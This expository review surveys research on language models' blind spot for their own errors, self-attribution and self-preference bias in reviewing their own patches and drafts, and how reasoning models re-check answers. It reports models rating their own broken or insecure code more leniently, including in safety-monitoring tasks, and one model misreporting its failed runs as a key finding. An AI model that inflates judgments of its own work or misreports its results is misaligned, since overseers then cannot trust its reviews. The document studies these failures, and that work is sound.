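Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model further on example conversations. People writing or choosing examples prefer polished answers, so a model rarely sees an answer that starts wrong and then corrects itself. Tsui counted words and phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in eight collections of training examples. The median was zero in the five collections of ordinary examples, and 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning models' output. The comparison is rough, because such words don't always introduce a correction and reasoning models' output is much longer.

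Training a model on corrections is a stronger test. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of a reasoning model's output, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy when the error was in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic.

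The ratio improved partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot after training was 34.7%, but would have been about 44% if that accuracy had not changed. Accuracy on the user's errors also fell on the trivial questions, while on PRM800K-SC accuracy rose in both positions. The training clearly made the model better at correcting errors in its own turn, but the 76.0% somewhat overstates the gain.

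### A direction for conversational role

Tsui also looked inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. Tsui recorded them at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. If $h_{\text{own}}^{(i)}$ and $h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}$ are the activations for error $i$, the average difference over $N$ errors is

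$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Subtracting $d$ from the activations while the model reads an error in its own turn should make it process the error more as if the user had written it. Subtracting three times $d$ raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect, and shifting the activations in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to zero. A direction calculated from GSM8K-SC also worked on the other sets, although Qwen's blind spot on the trivial questions was too small for a clear test.

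This is good evidence that the direction affects correction, but the direction doesn't explain the whole blind spot. The increase to 25.8% closed a little over a third of the gap with Llama's 65.2% accuracy on errors in the user's turn. Subtracting a larger multiple of $d$ sometimes gave worse results. On the trivial questions, Llama reached 48.6% when Tsui subtracted three times $d$ but only 27.3% at five times.

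Tsui makes the claim only about conversational role, not authorship. Moving an error from the model's turn to the user's changes both its apparent author and its position, because the model replies to the user's error in a new turn. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also can't show whether models recognise their own writing, since somebody else produced most of the errors in "their" turns.

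### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The average includes the trivial questions, on which models did slightly better with "Wait" than with the error in the user's turn. This partly offset the gaps that remained on the mathematics sets. On PRM800K-SC, accuracy with "Wait" was still almost 12 points lower than with the error in the user's turn.

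"Wait" seems to work by a different mechanism from the role direction. It moved the two models' activations along that direction by less than a tenth of $d$, whereas Tsui had to subtract one to five times $d$ to change the models' behaviour. "Wait" may work because people often write it just before reconsidering what they have said, so the model continues in the same way.

Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so adding "Wait" here amounts to oracle feedback, and the benchmark can't show the word's harm rate.

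In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model flags a false claim depends more on the role the claim is attributed to than on its wording. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions made the model significantly more likely to explicitly call the claim wrong.

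Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false claims in maths problems when they were only in its own reasoning. It rejected 60.0% of them when a user's message repeated the claim, and 56.7% when that message also began with "Wait". This doesn't refute Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it and was already reconsidering, rather than being interrupted by a user.

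Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition separately. For Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the share of explicit rejections by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 23.3 points when neutral tags set the copy apart and 53.3 when it was labelled as a memory. Each figure comes from just 30 problems.

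The final answers hardly changed. The models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure to correct the claim, but Tsui scored final answers and would have counted it as a success. The two studies therefore measure different failures, and the large gains in explicit rejection don't show that changing the label makes answers more accurate.

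In a separate test, Chen and colleagues did find a large effect on final answers. They planted false claims in maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved. The model adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or a memory. An instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the figure for memories to 70%.

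### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. Let $h_t$ be the activations at step $t$. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change at one step affects the next, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect over $T$ steps:

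$$\delta h_T = F_T\,\delta h_0, \qquad F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. If $\rho$ is below 1, applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes any disturbance die out. Otherwise, some disturbances persist or grow. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. On their account, an error in the model's own output then never fades and biases everything that follows towards itself, while an error from outside enters as ordinary text, which the model can judge from an undisturbed state.

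The theory depends mainly on that last assumption, which doesn't fit the experiment the theory is meant to explain. In Tsui's test, the researcher supplied the text of both errors, and the model reads both in the same way. The theory also treats each step's activations as the previous step's plus a correction. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that kind of addition happens between layers at the same position in the text, not from one word to the next.

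The mathematics has a further gap, because $\rho$ describes what happens when $F_T$ acts repeatedly, whereas the model goes through those $T$ steps once. A matrix with a small spectral radius can still greatly enlarge a disturbance in a single application. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

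Here $\rho$ is 0.5, but the disturbance grows about tenfold. The link to detection is also an assumption. A growing disturbance might be easier to notice, and one that fades might do so without the model correcting the error.

Petrova and Vejsiu also derive a condition for words such as "Wait". They write $\kappa$ for the relative size of the disturbance that the word causes, and claim that it triggers correction when

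$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The calculation in their proof gives the opposite inequality, and they reverse it with a verbal argument. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word would pass. They acknowledge the condition is empty in that range, but it is the only range in which their theory predicts a blind spot. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot for it to remove.

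Their measurements follow the predicted pattern. Two models without reasoning training had estimated values of $\rho$ above 1 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models had values below 1 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But reasoning models differ from other models in many ways, so $\rho$ may not be the cause. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because these four blind spots average 35.7%, but the main results give 64.5% for the same four models without intervention, the same figure as Tsui's average for 14 models. The training data explanation has much better support, because Tsui changed the data and saw the blind spot shrink.

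### What changes in reasoning models

Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots, and that some corrected errors more often in their own turn than in the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on a reasoning model's output, corrected 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in the user's. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on errors in its own turn from 11.7% to 84.3%. Adding "Wait" with thinking mode off raised it to 86.8%, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed.

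The same DeepSeek model still has a blind spot on logical-deduction puzzles. It corrected 90.5% of errors in the user's turn but only 69.4% in its own, a relative drop of 23.3%.

von Recum and colleagues tested whether reasoning models can recover from errors in the middle of a chain of thought. They took correct chains by nine open models, cut each one at five different points, and inserted material such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The same model then continued from there eight times. Most models nearly always recovered, and the two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between them. But the researchers used only problems that all the models had already solved, so the models probably knew enough to reject what had been inserted. Like Tsui's planted errors, these tests show what models do with mistakes they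 can recognise.

When "Wait" was added after a wrong step, the share of logic problems on which most continuations succeeded rose by less than one percentage point, because the models usually succeeded without it. After a correct step written by another model, adding "Wait" changed that share by between −0.04 and 0.57 points. This is modest evidence that "Wait" does little harm in reasoning models, at least on problems they can already solve. It helped most when the inserted text was the start of a chain of thought on an unrelated subject. Near the beginning of the chain, that gain was 20.5 points.

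Paraphrasing a model's earlier reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The paraphrases were more assertive, and the models continued in that style. About 8% of their next sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15% normally. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover, although the paraphrasing may have changed other things as well.

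*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked to, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts were in their own reasoning. Short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more than smaller ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a flawed first step can substantially lower accuracy, which partly agrees with von Recum and colleagues' finding that early disturbances did more damage than late ones.

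Reasoning models showed small blind spots in tests with planted errors, but Tsui's check on naturally made errors included no reasoning models. It is therefore still unknown how many of their own mistakes these models could correct if a user had written the same words.

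## Reviewing its own work in the same conversation and in a fresh one

In the blind-spot tests, researchers planted errors in a model's own turn but never asked it to look for them. People who use models to write code or documents often ask for a review, and they can do so in the same conversation or paste the work into a new one. In a new conversation, the model can't see the original instructions, the earlier drafts or any sign of who wrote the work. Whether this improves the review seems to depend on whether the model is rating the work, deciding on a proposed fix, or finding errors unaided.

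### One patch, rated in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models try to fix real software problems and then rate their own fixes. The problems came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from faults reported in open-source projects. The model read the report and the relevant files and wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), which was then checked with the project's own tests. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

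They asked for a rating of the patch's correctness, from 1 to 10, in three settings:

- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.
- In a later turn, the patch stood in the model's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In a new conversation, the user presented the patch as "a proposed code patch" without naming an author.

Because the patch stays the same, its style and quality can't explain a difference between the ratings. If the model rates the patch more favourably when it appears in the model's own turn, the difference is self-attribution bias.

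The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

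An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the turn that produced the patch. The model therefore put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, respectively.

If a model gave all its own patches two extra points, its AUROC would stay the same because the patches' order wouldn't change. Suppose three working patches get ratings of 7, 8 and 9, and three broken ones get 2, 4 and 6. The AUROC is 1. If only the broken patches gain two points, they rise to 4, 6 and 8, and the AUROC falls to 7.5/9, or 0.83. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings of broken patches did rise more than ratings of working ones. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Either way, someone who accepts every patch above a fixed score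 will let through more broken code.

An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a reviewer that didn't run the tests, so most of the broken patches must have been easy to recognise. The bias could be larger or smaller on code that is hard even for a fresh reviewer to judge. The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, but the caption of the matching plot describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. The figures are best read as an example from one model rather than an average. All ten models in the study showed the bias, though some didn't show it in every setting.

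### Where the patch stands and who wrote it

A follow-up question might invite higher ratings than a request in a new conversation. To test this, the researchers also placed other models' patches in the reviewer's own turn. The AUROC stayed at 0.99, and across pairs of models the inflation was concentrated where the reviewer had written the patch. The bias on code correctness therefore required both that the patch appear in the model's own turn and that the model had written it.

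Testing a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere is convenient, but it would have given 0.99 and hidden the problem. The result also differs from Tsui's, where models overlooked errors in their own turn even though someone else had written most of them. A direct request for a rating, which Tsui's models didn't get, may remove part of the difficulty.

It is unclear how a model tells its own patch from another model's. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave higher ratings to familiar text, meaning text they could easily predict. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation here, because the patch was just as familiar in the new conversation but got a lower rating there.

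Merely telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers described the same patch as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author, and each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. In the hidden-answer experiment, crediting an answer to another model did remove the choice-supportive bias, but that prompt also cast doubt on the other model's accuracy.

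Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room for hidden reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers suggest that where the bias did shrink, it was because the long reasoning made the conversation look less like the one in which the model had written the patch. The tests of stated authorship and reasoning length used ratings of how risky insecure code was, which is one of several safety-monitoring tasks where the bias appeared. They are therefore only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

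### Preferring its own work to someone else's

Researchers had already found that models favour their own writing over other people's or other models', a bias called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own texts, and that models better at recognising their own texts tended to prefer them more strongly. Self-preference arises when a model compares different texts, whereas self-attribution bias means that a model judges the same text differently depending on where it appears.

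*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-bias, a model's tendency to favour its own output, in loops of feedback and revision. All six models tested showed it, on translation, mathematics and writing under constraints. The loop made the text more fluent and easier to understand but also amplified the bias. If a model uses its own scores to decide whether a revision worked, those scores could therefore rise even when the answer has not improved. Accurate feedback from outside reduced the bias, and larger models had less of it.

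A model's preference for its own work isn't always a mistake, because a strong model's answer may really be the better one. A model that misunderstands a question will tend to answer it wrongly and rate that answer highly, but this may not be self-preference, because it might rate the same mistake from another model just as highly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using other models of matching ability as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

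The direction of the bias also varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down, and 3 showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. The general claim that language models favour their own output is therefore too strong, at least when the measure tries to account for quality.

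*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested ranked its own medical answers more favourably than other models ranked them. This bias fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer. Models also favoured answers from others in their family about as much as their own, which suggests that shared standards or style matter more than knowing which model wrote an answer.

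Recent models still show the problem in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models' preference was mistaken, but it could come from poor judgement of quality rather than from favouring their own work, because a model that can't recognise what makes a chart cluttered will both draw a cluttered chart and approve of it.

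A model that misreads its own work can seem confident in it, as happened in an earlier round of these tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Accepting a fix that a program has checked

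Ratings of quality are hard to score because someone has to decide what the right rating is. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) avoids this problem by using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. Four models wrote drafts, some under a prompt that made the models rush, and the program picked out the drafts that broke an instruction. For each of these drafts, the researchers generated small edits and kept one that made the draft follow an instruction it had broken, without breaking any it already followed.

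The model that wrote each draft decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, so the draft needed no label to identify its author. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt called the text "a draft response". Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit. The researchers repeated each decision three times.

Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own writing, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. If models defended their own writing, the first figure should have been higher than the second. The difference was −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the experiment detected no effect of authorship in either direction.

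| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by a fresh model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

The main weakness of the design is that the fresh model always came from a different family, and some families are stricter than others. In the table, all four authors rejected about 15% of the edits, while the fresh models' rate ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Llama's large negative difference is therefore probably due more to the models it was compared with than to Llama. Taken at face value, the interval allows authors to be at most 2.7 points more resistant than fresh models. But it covers only sampling error, and strict fresh models could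 be hiding a larger effect. Showing each draft to the same model in a new conversation, as Khullar and colleagues did with patches, would have removed the problem.

Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on these instructions, so the result may not apply to the strongest models. An earlier pilot with two models changed only the label, describing each draft to the same model either as its own or as another model's. The model accepted 44.3% of the good edits when the draft was described as its own and 43.5% when it was described as another model's. The pilot had only 11 drafts, but its result agrees with the finding that stating authorship makes little difference.

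GPT-4o-mini classified 38 of the authors' 39 rejections as objections to a flaw in the edit and one as a preference for the original. This is weak evidence of impartiality, since a biased reviewer could also cite flaws, but some of the objections were probably right. One author complained that an edit added the required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check.

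### Looking for errors in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a harder task, in which the reviewer has to find the errors itself. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each. For instance, one script was made to credit OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic created.

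The same model reviewed each piece under four conditions, three times each. Song scored the reviews by precision, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives averages over individual reviews.

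| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| First review, same session | the conversation that produced it | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | the original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review, same session | the conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

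Reviewing in a new session worked reliably better than reviewing a second time in the same session (p = 0.004), but not reliably better than reviewing once in the same session (p = 0.26). The difference between a new session and a new session that also contained the request was close to significant (p = 0.057).

These are the corrected results. The first version of the paper reported that a new session beat all three alternatives, but it had tested only the first of three runs. The new session scored 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, where it did not come first. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its reported problems appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. With that run included, the new session would have been significantly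 better than all three alternatives.

Even the remaining result has an alternative explanation. According to the later paper on these data, the prompt specified for the second review told the model to focus on parts it hadn't pointed out before. A reviewer that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported, so its score will be lower than a fresh reviewer's even if the two same-session reviews together find just as much.

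A fairer comparison counts the errors found by either of two reviews. In the first run, a single same-session review and a repeat review together matched 53 of the 150 errors, or 35%. Two new-session reviews together matched between 30% and 43%, depending on which runs were paired. On this measure, the new session has no clear advantage.

The language of the reviews also complicates the comparison. The earlier paper reports that same-session reviews were in Korean and new-session reviews in English. The later one reports that 20 of the 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English and that the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared each review's wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the scores of English reviews. The program also counted any real error other than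 the five planted ones as a false alarm.

Song also used new sessions to check the paper itself. One found 15 errors, and another found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. But the first published version still attributed figures to Tsui that don't appear in Tsui's paper.

### Why the task may matter

Guey and Bougault suggest that the bias depends on what the model does with the text, and the three kinds of experiment fit this reasonably well. A rating from 1 to 10 gives the model a lot of discretion over how hard to look, how much weight to give each doubt and which score to choose. Slight leniency in any of these decisions will raise the score.

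A proposed fix removes most of that discretion, because someone else has already found the fault and written the repair. The reviewer only has to compare two short versions of a text. This task won't reveal whether a model tends to judge its own work leniently by not looking for faults. A model can also rate the whole draft generously and still accept a small improvement.

When a model looks for errors unaided, its ability to detect them matters more than how leniently it judges. Opus 4.6 missed more than 70% of the planted errors both in a new session and in its first review in the same session. Errors the model can't detect go unreported in either session, so the choice of session can make less difference. A new session also lacks information about what the user wanted, although supplying the original request didn't raise the score in this experiment.

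These studies also differ in where the errors came from and who reviewed them. The patches contained the model's own mistakes, and the bias on code nearly disappeared when another model had written the patch. Song planted the errors afterwards, so the model was reviewing text that was not entirely its own, which may have weakened any bias. Guey and Bougault used genuine drafts but changed the reviewer's identity along with the conversation. Having one model rate, repair and search the same drafts, doing each task in both kinds of conversation, would show how much the task itself matters.

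### Asking a different model

A new conversation removes the history but keeps the reviewer's knowledge and habits, so the reviewer may still miss the same things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had three other models review the same 30 pieces of work: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

As single reviewers, the other models were not clearly better than Opus 4.6 in a new session, which scored an F1 of 28.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% when it saw only the work and 32.3% when it also saw the request, but neither difference from Opus 4.6 was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, scored 27.0% and 24.0% in the same two conditions.

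The benefit appeared when Song combined the two models' reviews. In the first run, Opus 4.6, reviewing in a new session, found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two new-session reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 (42.7%), which is 14.0 percentage points lower (95% interval for the difference, 6.7 to 22.0).

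The gain may not have come from using two different models. On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That difference of 4.1 percentage points could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been better at finding these errors, in which case using GPT-5.4 instead of Opus 4.6 as the reviewer would bring most of the benefit.

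The overlap between reviews gives some support to the idea that different models miss different errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two Opus 4.6 reviews in new sessions, both found 52.2% on average. The overlap was 59.9% between a new-session and a same-session Opus 4.6 review, so changing the conversation didn't noticeably change which errors the model found. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, it was 46.1%. These two models still missed many of the same errors. If their successes in the first run had been unrelated, their reviews would have found about 96 errors between them, rather than 85.

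The kind of work seemed to matter as well. On code, Opus 4.6 in a new session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 in its best set-up (40.7% against 37.2%). On tutorials, GPT-5.4 was well ahead (42.1% against 24.5%), and every set-up with another model beat every set-up with Opus 4.6. Song didn't test these differences for significance. A check on an older public set of model errors found almost no gain from mixing models (0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2), but it used much older models, which only had to judge whether each response contained an error.

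Another model also raises false alarms of its own when it reviews the work. A keyword search attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their own knowledge, most often because they flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent.

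## What reasoning models do when they re-check an answer

Reasoning models review their own answers without being asked. A model typically reaches an answer in its chain of thought, writes something like "Wait, let me double-check", and may state the same answer several more times before replying to the user. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counted the steps in such chains that express checking, doubt or a change of approach, and found that they often made up a third or more of all steps. To find out what this checking achieves, researchers have tracked the model's answer through the chain.

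### Following an answer through a chain of thought

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open reasoning models. The problems came from five mathematics datasets, ranging in difficulty from Math500, which is fairly easy for these models, to the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025.

Another language model then read each problem with the numbered lines of the chain and listed every line that gave an answer or was one trivial step from one. For example, if the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and a line gives N as 123,456, the candidate answer is 456. This extractor only needs to recognise what an answer would look like, not solve the problem.

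Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection, and sort reflections into five kinds:

- a right answer stays right
- a wrong answer stays the same
- a wrong answer becomes right
- a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer
- a right answer becomes wrong

A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong one stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

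People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%. They saw only lines that the extractor had picked, so the 94% doesn't measure how many candidates it missed. The extractor was also instructed to record every restatement of an answer. If a model writes "So the answer is 5" and repeats the 5 on the next line, the repeat counts as a confirmatory reflection even though the model checked nothing. The 90% therefore probably overstates how often models re-check and confirm an answer.

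### How often a wrong answer survives

A high confirmation rate isn't in itself evidence of bias, because a good checker should confirm right answers. Suppose 100 chains each contain an initial answer followed by five reflections, and 20 of the initial answers are wrong. A perfect checker would correct those 20 at the first reflection and confirm the answer in every other reflection, so only 20 of the 500 reflections, or 4%, would be corrective.

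These assumptions are close to the results for Qwen3-8B, which averaged four to seven candidate answers per chain, depending on the problem set, and got 81.2% of its first answers right. Most models also restated their answers more often on easy problems, where there were fewer errors to correct. Magistral Small, for example, averaged 9.3 candidates per chain on Math500 but 3.9 on AIME 2024.

The share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to repair is more informative. Kang and colleagues report accuracy at the first candidate ($a$) and at the end ($a'$). Dividing the gain by the share of wrong first answers gives a net repair rate:

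$$\frac{a'-a}{1-a} = w - \frac{a}{1-a}\,h$$

The harm rate $h$ can't be negative, so the true repair rate $w$ is at least this high. The last three columns of the table show the net rate for all five problem sets, for the two AIME contests, and for Math500.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair, all sets | Net repair, AIME | Net repair, Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
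| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 5% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 6% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 3% | 67% |

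Most wrong first answers therefore stayed wrong, either unchanged or replaced by another wrong answer, unless the models also changed many right answers to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues measured this more directly in two small models they trained, where the candidate after a wrong one was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. This rate counts every restatement, so a chain that repeats one wrong answer five times adds five failures.

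The model corrected far more of its errors on Math500 than on AIME, which is harder. This suggests that ability matters more than bias toward its earlier answers, since such a bias should appear on both sets. When the model gets an AIME problem wrong, it may just be unable to solve it.

Some of the Math500 repairs may be superficial, though. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the checks that two reasoning models wrote after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and in all five it changed the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. AIME answers are always whole numbers, which leaves little room for formatting errors, so formatting fixes could explain part of the gap between the two sets.

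Chen and colleagues also found that most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and seldom examined why an attempt had failed. In one of the rarer, more useful checks, DeepSeek-R1 found that its calculation gave a whole triangle an area of 81, although part of the triangle was supposed to have an area of 288. It traced the contradiction to coordinates that were meant only for drawing the figure, and started again without them.

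To see whether deeper checks would help, Chen and colleagues took 62 chains in which the models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each chain after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its approach. The models then corrected 43 of the 62, so many of these problems were within their ability. But the prompt was a form of oracle feedback, because it was given only after wrong answers. The researchers also report no comparison in which the models continued from the same point without the prompt.

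Even ordinary re-checking improves accuracy somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its output became 29.9% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which is a quarter more wrong answers. When they used a small additional model to predict from the question which problems would benefit from more checking, accuracy fell only to 81.8%, and the output was still 24.5% shorter.

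### What models learn from examples of re-checking

Models improve when they train on reasoning chains full of re-checking, which is puzzling because re-checking repairs so few answers. Kang and colleagues took chains written by Qwen3-8B and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Qwen3-8B then finished each shortened chain with a final answer. This gave six training sets with different amounts of reflection but the same total length, 28 million tokens. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

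On average, models trained on chains cut at the sixth candidate answer were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on chains cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better reflection for only 0.3. With chains by DeepSeek-R1 instead, better first answers accounted for a smaller share of the gain, 2.65 of 3.8 points.

All the training chains ended in right answers, including those cut at the first candidate, so they probably contained few examples of a model correcting a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues therefore varied the share of chains containing a correction from 0% to 100% in another experiment. This made no clear difference. For Llama, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one was 5.0% after training on no corrections and 5.3% after training only on chains with corrections. For Qwen, it was 4.1% and 3.6%.

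Kang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that training on a reasoning model's output made Llama-3.1-8B much better at correcting itself. But Tsui tested planted errors, which models usually have the knowledge to correct, whereas Kang and colleagues tested errors the models had made themselves.

It is less clear why more reflection in the examples should improve first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that it shows models several ways to solve each problem. Another possibility is that models learn to catch errors before they have a complete answer. Kang and colleagues' method would attribute such corrections to the first answer, because it starts counting reflection only when a candidate answer appears.

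Models do make corrections of this kind. In one example from *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a model calculates part of a molecular weight as 16 + 13, stops, and changes it to 16 + 29. When a check explicitly corrected a single step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to lead to the correct final answer (20% against 5%). In the training experiment, however, models reached their first answer in about the same number of tokens whichever set they had trained on, which gives no sign of more checking before that point.

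### Giving up right answers

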